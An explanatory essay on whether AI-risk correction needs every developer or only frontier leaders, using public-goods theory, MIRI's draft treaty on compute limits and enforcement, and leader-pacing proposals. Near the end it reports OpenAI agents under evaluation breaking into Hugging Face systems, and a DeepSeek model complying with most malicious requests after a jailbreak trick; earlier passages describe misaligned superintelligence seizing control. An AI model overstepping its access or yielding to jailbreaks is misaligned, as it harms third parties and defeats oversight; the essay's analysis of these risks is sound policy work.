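# Whether correcting AI risk needs every developer and country or only the leading ones

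## The question and the terms it needs

Many people who study the risks of advanced AI expect that if AI systems prove dangerous, developers will retrain or withdraw them and governments will restrict them, ending the danger before it becomes irreversible. People disagree about how complete this reaction must be. Suppose that five companies train systems of about the same ability, and tests show that such systems sometimes seek power in ways nobody intended. A fix exists, but it adds months to each training run and makes the finished system somewhat less capable. AI researchers call this kind of burden an alignment tax. Four of the companies adopt the fix, but the fifth does not.

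Whether the world is now safe depends on facts the story leaves out. The fifth company's system might be able to cause a catastrophe by itself, in which case the other four companies' efforts have added little safety. Or the four safer systems and the people who run them might be able to detect and contain whatever the fifth one does. Or the danger might come from the total amount of unsafe AI in use across the economy, so that fixing most of it removes most of the harm.

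"Correction" here means noticing that an AI system is dangerous or seeking power in unintended ways, and stopping, fixing or containing it before the harm is permanent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word in much this sense in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI. The definition leaves open who does the correcting, so it still counts as correction if a company changes nothing but outsiders contain its system in time.

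The number of countries needed to correct AI risk can be very different from the number of developers needed. A developer can fix the particular systems it trains and runs, while a country can bind every developer on its territory with one law. If the five companies are based in two countries, two governments could in principle cover all five. But a government may also run a military program that its own law exempts, or shelter a company that other governments want to stop. A holdout is a state or producer that refuses to join a rule, or joins and breaks it. It matters for AI risk only to the extent that someone under its protection can build or run a dangerous system.

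### Rules for combining many efforts

Economists studied the general form of this problem long before AI. A public good is something that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual contributions to a public good often do not simply add up, although the usual theory assumed they did. His example was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dike along his own piece of coast. As Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the sea floods the whole island over the lowest dike, so anyone who builds higher than the least willing neighbour wastes the extra effort.

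An aggregation rule combines the safety effort $x_i$ of each actor $i$ into one level of safety $X$ for everybody. Hirshleifer's rules are listed below, with the level of safety each one gives for three actors whose efforts are 9, 7 and 2.

| Rule | Formula | Efforts 9, 7, 2 | If the 2 becomes 3 | If the 9 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | $X = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ | 2 | 3 | 2 |
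| Best-shot | $X = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Summation | $X = x_1 + \dots + x_n$ | 18 | 19 | 19 |

The scales differ, so the 18 does not mean that a summation world is twice as safe as a best-shot world. The last two columns matter more because they show where another unit of effort would help. Under the weakest-link rule, only the actor doing the least can improve the result. Under best-shot, only the most successful actor can, and under summation it makes no difference who does the work.

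Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, applied the same classification to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Defence against an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one country that can deflect the asteroid protects everyone. Eradicating a disease such as smallpox follows the weakest-link rule, since a virus still circulating in one country can return to all the others. Greenhouse gas emissions add up across countries. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so one country's restraint can offset another's excess.

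Between these pure cases lies a good deal of middle ground. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

$$X = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

If every weight is 1, the rule is summation. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and all the others 0, it is the weakest-link rule. If the weights decline from the smallest contribution to the largest, the result is what economists call a "weaker-link" good, in which the least careful actor's effort matters most but the others' efforts also count. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, efforts of 2, 7 and 9 yield 7.75. One more unit of effort adds 1 if it comes from the least careful actor, but only ¼ if it comes from the most careful.

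In threshold forms, little happens until enough actors, or enough total effort, reach some level, and then the good appears all at once. Suppose safety requires at least two of the three actors to reach an effort of 5. Efforts of 9, 7 and 2 are enough, but if the 7 drops to 4, no one is safe. An AI equivalent would be a world that stays safe with one careless developer but not with two.

Brooks objects to the island example because a landowner worried about floods can build a dike around all of his own land, including the inland side, and then a neighbour's low dike does him no harm. Suppose two owners each hold half of a square island. An owner who encloses his own half must build three lengths of dike instead of two. The neighbour can use the inner wall and needs only two more, so the island ends up with five lengths where a joint sea wall would have taken four. Separate protection is wasteful,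 but it can even be the better arrangement if one owner cares little about floods. This objection is close to the centre of the dispute over AI, because the weakest-link rule holds only where other actors cannot protect themselves from one actor's failure without too great a burden. The minimum formula assumes that they cannot, but whether this is true depends on the defences available.

### Whose incentives set the outcome

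The table took the efforts as given. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, asks where they come from. Varian had computer security in mind, where many programmers and administrators share responsibility for one system. Each agent $i$ gains a value $v_i$ if the system works and pays $c_i$ for each unit of effort, and the probability $P(X)$ that it works rises with $X$, though by less and less. Left to itself, an agent wants more safety up to the point where the last unit is just worth its cost:

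$$v_i\,P'(X) = c_i$$

This condition gives each agent a preferred level of safety, which is higher the more the agent stands to gain relative to its costs.

Let the three preferred levels be 9, 7 and 2. Under summation, the keenest agent supplies 9. The other two supply nothing, because 9 is already more than either wanted, so the total is 9 instead of the 18 in the table. Under the weakest-link rule, the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the limit, so nobody has a reason to go above 2. The result can be lower still, because if everyone expects the others to stop at 1 or 0, no agent gains by supplying more alone. Under best-shot, Varian concludes that the keenest agent again supplies everything, but a keen agent who can commit to doing nothing may force a less keen one to step in, and experiments show people doing this.

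In Varian's model, when agents differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a summation system more reliable. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with unusually high costs of taking care. If all the agents are identical, Varian finds that adding more does not change weakest-link reliability. A sixth AI developer is therefore a problem in this model only if it is less careful than the other five. The model leaves out bad luck. If equally careful developers each had an independent 5% chance of a disastrous failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 23% with five developers and 40% with ten.

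Varian's treatment of liability is less often noticed and probably more useful for policy. Under summation, fining the agent who can prevent failure most cheaply works if the fine equals everyone else's losses. Under the weakest-link rule, strict liability (making an agent pay for harm however careful it was) does not in general produce the right level of effort. A negligence rule does, by setting a standard of care and holding liable only those who fall below it. Agents also learn from the standard what to expect of each other, which matters when many different levels of effort could be stable.

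### Free riding in the laboratory

If these incentives work as described, people should free ride least under the weakest-link rule, where slacking also hurts the slacker, and most under best-shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) tested this with pairs of players under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the prediction when players moved in turn, but when they chose at the same time, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

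The best-shot result has held up well. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, had 126 people play 14 rounds of a two-player game, with a new partner each round and one of three sets of rules per session. In the best-shot version, the first mover would buy 9 units if playing alone and the second mover would buy 8. If both players are selfish, the first mover should buy nothing and earn $1.14, leaving the second to buy all 8 units and earn $0.35. Over the last five rounds, 61% of best-shot games ended this way. When contributions added up instead, the selfish prediction held in only 17% of games where players took turns and 1% of games where they chose simultaneously. Players tended to share the burden when both contributions counted, but under best-shot rules, where a second contribution is mostly wasted, the second mover usually bought all the units.

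The encouraging results from weakest-link games depend on group size. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) describes a standard version in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and receives 0.6, plus 0.2 times the lowest number anyone picked, minus 0.1 times their own number. If everybody picks 7, everybody gets 1.3. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 gets 0.1, whereas picking 1 guarantees 0.7. Pairs and trios tend to do well. With four or more players, the numbers usually fall quickly to the bottom of the range. Nobody gains from this, but if even one player might pick a low number, it makes sense for the others to do the same. Cartwright and colleagues let one player in a group of four choose first, in public. In some groups the other players raised their numbers after the leader picked a high one, but most groups stayed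 inefficient.

Punishing the lowest contributor also works less well under a weakest-link rule, where the lowest contribution sets the whole group's outcome. In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) had 272 economics students play in teams of four and excluded the lowest contributor from each round's payoff. When the average or highest contribution set the team's output, contributions rose almost to the maximum. When the lowest contribution set it, they rose strongly only if the excluded player's share went to the others. The excluded player's low contribution still limited the team's output. By analogy, if a ban takes away a careless AI developer's customers but leaves its system running, that system still determines everyone's safety under a weakest-link rule.

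It is uncertain how far any of this applies to companies and states. An AI developer that skips the alignment tax can perhaps use the savings to overtake the others, which a student who picked a low number could not do, so the developer's temptation may be stronger. Developers may also hide what safety costs them, and Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient when costs are private. But governments can negotiate and inspect, and Cartwright and colleagues cite several experiments in which talking beforehand reduced the collapse.

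### Every capable actor, every leader, or one safe leader

Three claims about AI are easy to run together:

- **Every capable actor** must be corrected, meaning anyone able to build or run a sufficiently dangerous system.
- **Every leader** must be corrected, but those behind can wait.
- **One safe leader** is enough.

Here, a leader is a frontier developer, meaning an organization whose best system is at or near the highest capability reached so far. In the example below, "near" means no more than six months behind. A developer or country further behind is a laggard.

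Suppose the five companies from the beginning have safety efforts of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2, and the careless fifth company is a year behind but already capable enough to be dangerous. The world's safety is then 2 if every capable actor counts, 7 if only the leaders count, and 9 if one safe leader is enough. If the fifth company catches up, the every-leader answer drops from 7 to 2, while the one-safe-leader answer stays at 9.

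The view that only the leaders need correcting is a weakest-link claim applied to a shorter list, rather than a compromise between the weakest-link and best-shot rules. One reckless company on that list is enough for correction to fail, just as one reckless company anywhere is enough under the stricter view. Anyone who holds this view must also explain why companies behind the leaders can safely wait. A company a year behind may in a year have the capability that made today's leaders dangerous, so something must have changed by then, such as better defences or a rule that stops the company.

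For one safe AI leader to be enough, that leader would have to do something that protects everyone else. Making its own system harmless would not by itself protect anyone from a rival's system. Asteroid defence is a best-shot good because the country that deflects the asteroid protects every other country too.

### The rule can change with the hazard

There is also no reason to expect one rule to fit everything that AI might do. A small group that wants to misuse AI deliberately, for instance to build a weapon, will look for whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, and strict safeguards on other models will not hinder it. This kind of misuse is therefore close to a pure weakest-link problem. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because anyone can download their trained parameters, so developers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards.

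Loss of control of a single system is harder to classify. If one escaped system could overpower any response from people and other AI systems, the least careful developer determines the outcome for everyone. If others can contain it, their efforts count too, and the rule becomes closer to weaker-link or even best-shot.

Some harms build up across many systems that would not be disastrous alone, as when institutions hand over one decision after another to AI that serves them slightly badly. These harms follow something like summation, perhaps with a threshold past which people can no longer regain control of the decisions. The number of uncorrected developers then matters less than how much the world uses their systems. If one of five companies has 60% of the market, correcting the other four leaves most of the problem in place. A tiny laboratory that releases a dangerous open-weight model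 could be the weakest link for misuse while adding almost nothing to this kind of harm.

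## The case that every capable developer must be covered

People who want every capable developer corrected are mostly worried about an AI system that nobody could contain once it existed. A superintelligence is an AI system substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and a misaligned one pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", with anything like today's understanding of AI, would lead to human extinction. They do not claim that superintelligence can never be safe.

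Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from that claim and draft a treaty to match it, also for MIRI. The argument for covering everyone runs roughly as follows:

1. A misaligned superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone.
2. The ability to build one spreads beyond the developers who have it first.
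3. The developers and governments who gain this ability differ in how careful they are.
4. So people are safe only as long as nobody builds one unsafely.

A modern AI system's goals come from an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, and nobody can adjust those weights afterwards to give the system a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues fear that a capable enough system with the wrong goals would kill people, either deliberately, to stop them from building competing AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The danger would be the same whichever country the system came from.

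The draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It is hard to dispute that such a system would endanger everyone, but a careless developer might not be able to build one while others had capable AI and strong defences. Scher and colleagues expect defences to fall short because they think at least one new technology, such as biological weapons, will probably be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

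They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a companion page to their book, that some nations might be reckless enough to go ahead even if most understood the danger. More actors also mean more chances for one of them to misjudge the risk, an effect philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

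Covering every capable developer does not require every country to agree, because a country that rejects the treaty is still covered if it cannot get the chips. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition led by the United States and China would be enough, provided it could either bring other potential developers in or suppress their work.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made a more general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually produce a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic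 default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which demand quite different responses.

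| Type | Example | Where the danger comes from | What would make the world stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Near-perfect policing of individuals, in every state |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Global governance strong enough to bind those actors |
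| 2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many actors each do slight damage | Rules that most actors follow, with room for a few violators |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" (a physics experiment that destroys the planet) | Well-meaning actors overlook a hidden risk | Caution by the first actor and by those who follow |

Easy mass destruction is the purest weakest-link problem of the four. Bostrom argues that if a single malicious use of some biological agent could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of preventing it. He suggests that persuading half the people who want mass destruction to change their minds might cut this risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take to cause such a catastrophe.

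Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligence as Type-2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Only a few actors matter in such a race, so a change of attitude in two or three powerful states could help a great deal. In theory, a sufficiently dominant superpower could also impose a solution on the rest. But if the computing power needed to build a superintelligence keeps falling, small groups will eventually be able to build one too. The problem then becomes Type-1, and stopping them would require watching almost everybody. Much of the MIRI draft makes sense as an attempt to keep the problem from becoming Type-1.

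Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Competition and caution

Some survey evidence suggests that competition could make developers careless. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and could revise their own (the Delphi method). One of the 24 risks in the survey was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts who rated it gave it, on average, a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in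 losses. The average fell to about 7% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.

Saeri and colleagues see a collective-action problem, because a developer that slows down for safety puts only itself at a competitive disadvantage. They add that domestic regulation may not be enough for risks that cross borders, as this one does.

The survey supports the claim that racing erodes caution, but it does not test whether one reckless developer endangers all the others. The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI as moderately to highly vulnerable to most risks, but Saeri and colleagues connect those ratings with lawsuits, lost reputation and regulation, and do not mention a rival's dangerous system there. The drop from 16.6% to 7% is also slightly at odds with a strict weakest-link rule, because it suggests that the panel expected fairly ordinary measures to remove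 more than half of the risk. That is weak evidence, though. The survey described those measures so briefly that some experts may have pictured worldwide rules and others a few national ones. The panel may also have been more worried about AI than other experts are, and the threshold for catastrophe was far below human extinction.

### What the draft treaty would ban

The MIRI draft limits AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. It also limits how many AI chips anyone may keep together without monitoring, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit.

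| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Report in advance, use only listed methods, obtain written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP | Ban |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

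The ban on large training runs would have applied to many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models. Because many of them are open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, the draft has a separate, lower limit to stop anyone from improving them much. A new international body could permit exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

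Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as best guesses, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same numbers.

The chip limit and the training limits fit together. With realistic but optimistic settings, one H100 performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, so the time that $N$ chips need for a training run of $C$ operations is

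$$t = \frac{C}{N \times 10^{15}} \text{ seconds}$$

Sixteen chips would reach the monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$ in about a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level of $10^{24}$. A thousand chips would reach the banned level in 12 days, and 100,000 in less than three hours.

### Finding the chips

MIRI argues that an authority would not have to supervise every AI developer on earth, because only developers with large computing clusters can train dangerous systems. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. New chips are also fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips used in AI hardware, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

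Under the draft, each country has 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities. The owners keep their chips and may run existing AI models on them. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would check that nobody was training a forbidden model, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. An appendix gives a slower timetable, in which countries register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day but those near the 16-chip limit only in the second year.

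This answer works well for the biggest data centres, whose power lines and waste heat satellites can detect, but it gets weaker as clusters shrink. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also believe smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the training limit in under two weeks. This would not necessarily be a disaster, because the limit is meant to be well below the dangerous level, but the safety margin depends on a guess about where that level is.

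### When less computing power is enough

The margin also shrinks over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to a third each year. After $t$ years, $16/3^t$ chips can do what 16 could do at the start. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At that rate, an ordinary PC would match the original 16-chip cluster after about 3.5 to 4.6 years. If the trend has held since August 2025, a training run at the $10^{24}$ limit now achieves what would have taken about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP then, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

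The draft's first response is to make the limits adjustable. In an emergency, the head of the international body could lower them at once for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. But relying only on lower limits would eventually require inspectors to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of progress.

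So the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in some organizations, and offering whistleblowers protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

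This is probably the weakest part of the plan, although the rest depends on it. Satellites can spot a data centre, but they can't detect a research idea. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a different approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft, Scher (2025) also acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

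The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do research that would bring superintelligence much closer. Much stronger models have appeared since. Once a model can do such research, inspectors must also check what existing models are working on, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than spotting a new training run.

### Starting with two governments

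The treaty would begin with the United States and China, the only initial members of its governing council. An appendix outlines one possible path to it, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The two governments would first make joint declarations and share some information. Later they would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them while other countries joined in. A formal treaty covering these arrangements would come last. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist.

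Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members would not normally sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet. Members would have no duty to spy on outsiders or enforce the ban against them, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to do so. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

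These terms are stricter than those of the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. That treaty has survived several countries acquiring nuclear weapons outside it, but MIRI believes a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

The two founders, the United States and China, would be the hardest members to hold to the rules. Any member can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the council must approve it by consensus, so under the current text either founder could apparently veto an inspection on its own territory. To check on the other, each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the inspectors already inside the other's declared facilities.

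### Surveillance and force

Critics of universal coverage worry about what it would take to enforce. Bostrom describes an extreme form of enforcement, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He does not recommend it. Such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and if the wrong people captured a world government, they might never have to give it up. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts Bostrom's suggestion that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

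The MIRI draft calls for much less than this. It would monitor large clusters, chip factories and a limited group of researchers, and leave most people alone. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. On that course, even if someone built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it.

That comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because they also believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment, and a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody in charge. The better reply is that the surveillance stays narrow as long as dangerous training needs many chips. But that reply depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part to enforce without intrusive surveillance.

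Monitoring does not stop a government that breaks the rules openly. For that case, the draft allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against members or outsiders, including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions require credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, and they must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, members must first try sanctions and similar measures. Members also promise not to retaliate against a strike that meets these conditions.

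A country outside the treaty makes no such promise. Scher and colleagues hope that spelling out the threat will deter anyone from testing it, and it might deter a small state with one large data centre. But a strike on a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that the treaty's members would most want to avoid. The United States and China are both nuclear-armed, so the threat is least believable against the two countries where most frontier development takes place.

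## The case that correcting the leaders is enough

MIRI's draft treaty starts with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there. Some people see this as a reason to concentrate on the leaders and worry much less about everyone else. In one version of this view, a single safe leader gets so far ahead that it can stop or defeat unsafe rivals. In another, a few leaders correct their own systems, agree on who may have advanced chips and models, and use their head start to prepare for whatever slower developers build later. Few people hold either version in its pure form. For example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and probably the best-known advocate of a lead for democracies, also wants an agreement with China if compliance can be checked.

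### One leader far ahead

Bostrom gave the single-leader version its main concept, the "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has this advantage if its technology and other strengths are great enough for it to dominate the world completely. Whether the front-runner would get one depends largely on how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If that takes days, a lead of a few weeks may be enough, because the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy, buy or steal what they lack. Bostrom thought that if it takes months or years, the leader might or might not gain the advantage.

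A leader may also choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

Yudkowsky calls what the leader would have to do a "pivotal act", meaning something big enough to keep anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. His usual example, in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He meant this to illustrate the scale required, and he is pessimistic about the whole approach. Any AI able to do this could also kill everyone if its makers had got its goals wrong, so the leader would have to solve alignment for a very powerful system, probably in a hurry, before it could protect anybody. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that a company known to be planning a pivotal act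 would frighten everyone else and make cooperation harder.

Proposals for a democratic lead are less drastic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies need a healthy lead over China, partly so that they can use some of it for safety work when the danger is greatest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and says that better enforcement could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months. The abilities that American companies release in 2028 would then not reach China until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use the interval to set rules and secure their software.

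In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

These proposals mostly address a different danger from the one pivotal acts are meant to prevent. The 2028 paper is mainly about what the Chinese government would do with AI that works as intended, such as automating repression or strengthening its army. A two-year lead would delay a careless Chinese system by two years but not prevent it. In his latest essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says his strategy is not a race to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes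 an unsafe one.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $v$ of its usual pace, while the follower continues at a fraction $f$ of that pace, with $f$ larger than $v$. The follower catches up after $L/(f-v)$ months. By then the leader has gained this much extra time for safety work, compared with going at full speed:

$$T = \frac{L(1-v)}{f-v}$$

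If the follower continues at full pace ($f=1$), then $T = L$ whatever the leader does. A six-month lead gives six extra months, whether the leader stops for six months or works at half speed for a year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. The United States could not gain that time now by slowing down on its own, because its lead is too short. It would need about the lead that Anthropic hopes it will have in 2028, and it would use up all of that lead.

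Slowing the follower gives the leader much more time. If export rules on chips held the follower to three-quarters of the leader's usual pace, a leader with a six-month lead could work at half speed for two years before the follower caught up. It would then have an extra year to make what is usually one year of progress. The follower might also slow down because the leader does. Anthropic says that Chinese companies keep up partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, and they would have less to copy if the American models improved more slowly.

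If an American developer slows down alone, however, another American developer will probably overtake it long before a Chinese one does. The national lead is therefore useful for safety only if American developers slow down together.

### Several leaders acting together

Amodei proposed three steps in his September 2026 essay. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model. In November he added an outline for American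 legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from building its own successors without restraint.

This view has some support in the industry. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

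In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to admit outside evaluators too. Promises are easy to make, but this one suggests that one leader's example can influence another.

### Why laggards might copy safe methods

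The plan is much easier if companies behind the leaders adopt safe methods voluntarily. Once the leader publishes a safety method, other developers no longer have to pay to discover it, but they still bear the cost of using it, called the alignment tax. Even a company that cares only about itself will accept this cost if it gains more from a more reliable product, fewer accidents or easier recruitment.

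The alignment tax can be negative, meaning that a technique that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly as an alignment technique. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model with more than 100 times as many parameters. Other developers had a strong commercial reason to copy the method, and they did.

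Amodei's "race to the top" adds social pressure. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The evidence is his own account, and he has an obvious interest in people believing it.

For the newest safeguards, the tax is clearly above zero. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's treaty drafters cite, even a 20% surcharge on all of a company's computing would set it back only two months:

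$$\frac{\log 1.2}{\log 3} \approx 0.17 \text{ years}$$

The real overhead is less than 20%, since it applies only to the runs being monitored, but that figure leaves out the "great cost and delays" OpenAI reports from rebuilding its research systems. A company with a two-year lead could easily absorb a two-month delay, but the same delay might decide who is ahead when companies are nearly level.

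Safety practices have spread less well to China. Anthropic's 2028 paper says that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies published any safety test results in 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8%. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, so it had reason to pick unflattering numbers, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

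The gap probably has more to do with who benefits than with cost. Safeguards against misuse mainly protect third parties, so a lagging developer that adopts them bears the cost and gets little in return. Developers do want their systems to obey them, so they have a selfish reason to copy methods that prevent obvious misbehaviour. They have less reason to fix a flaw that would show only in a much more capable model, because the current product sells just as well with it. Lagging developers can therefore be relied on least to copy safeguards against misuse and against the hidden misalignment that worries MIRI most.

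### OpenAI's pauses

The main argument against leaders slowing down voluntarily is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which whoever slows down alone loses customers and influence. Employees of the leading companies made this point in the July letter, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A small test of the argument began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Over the following weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many smaller research jobs that did not yet meet new security rules. OpenAI also took these steps because its unreleased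 model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

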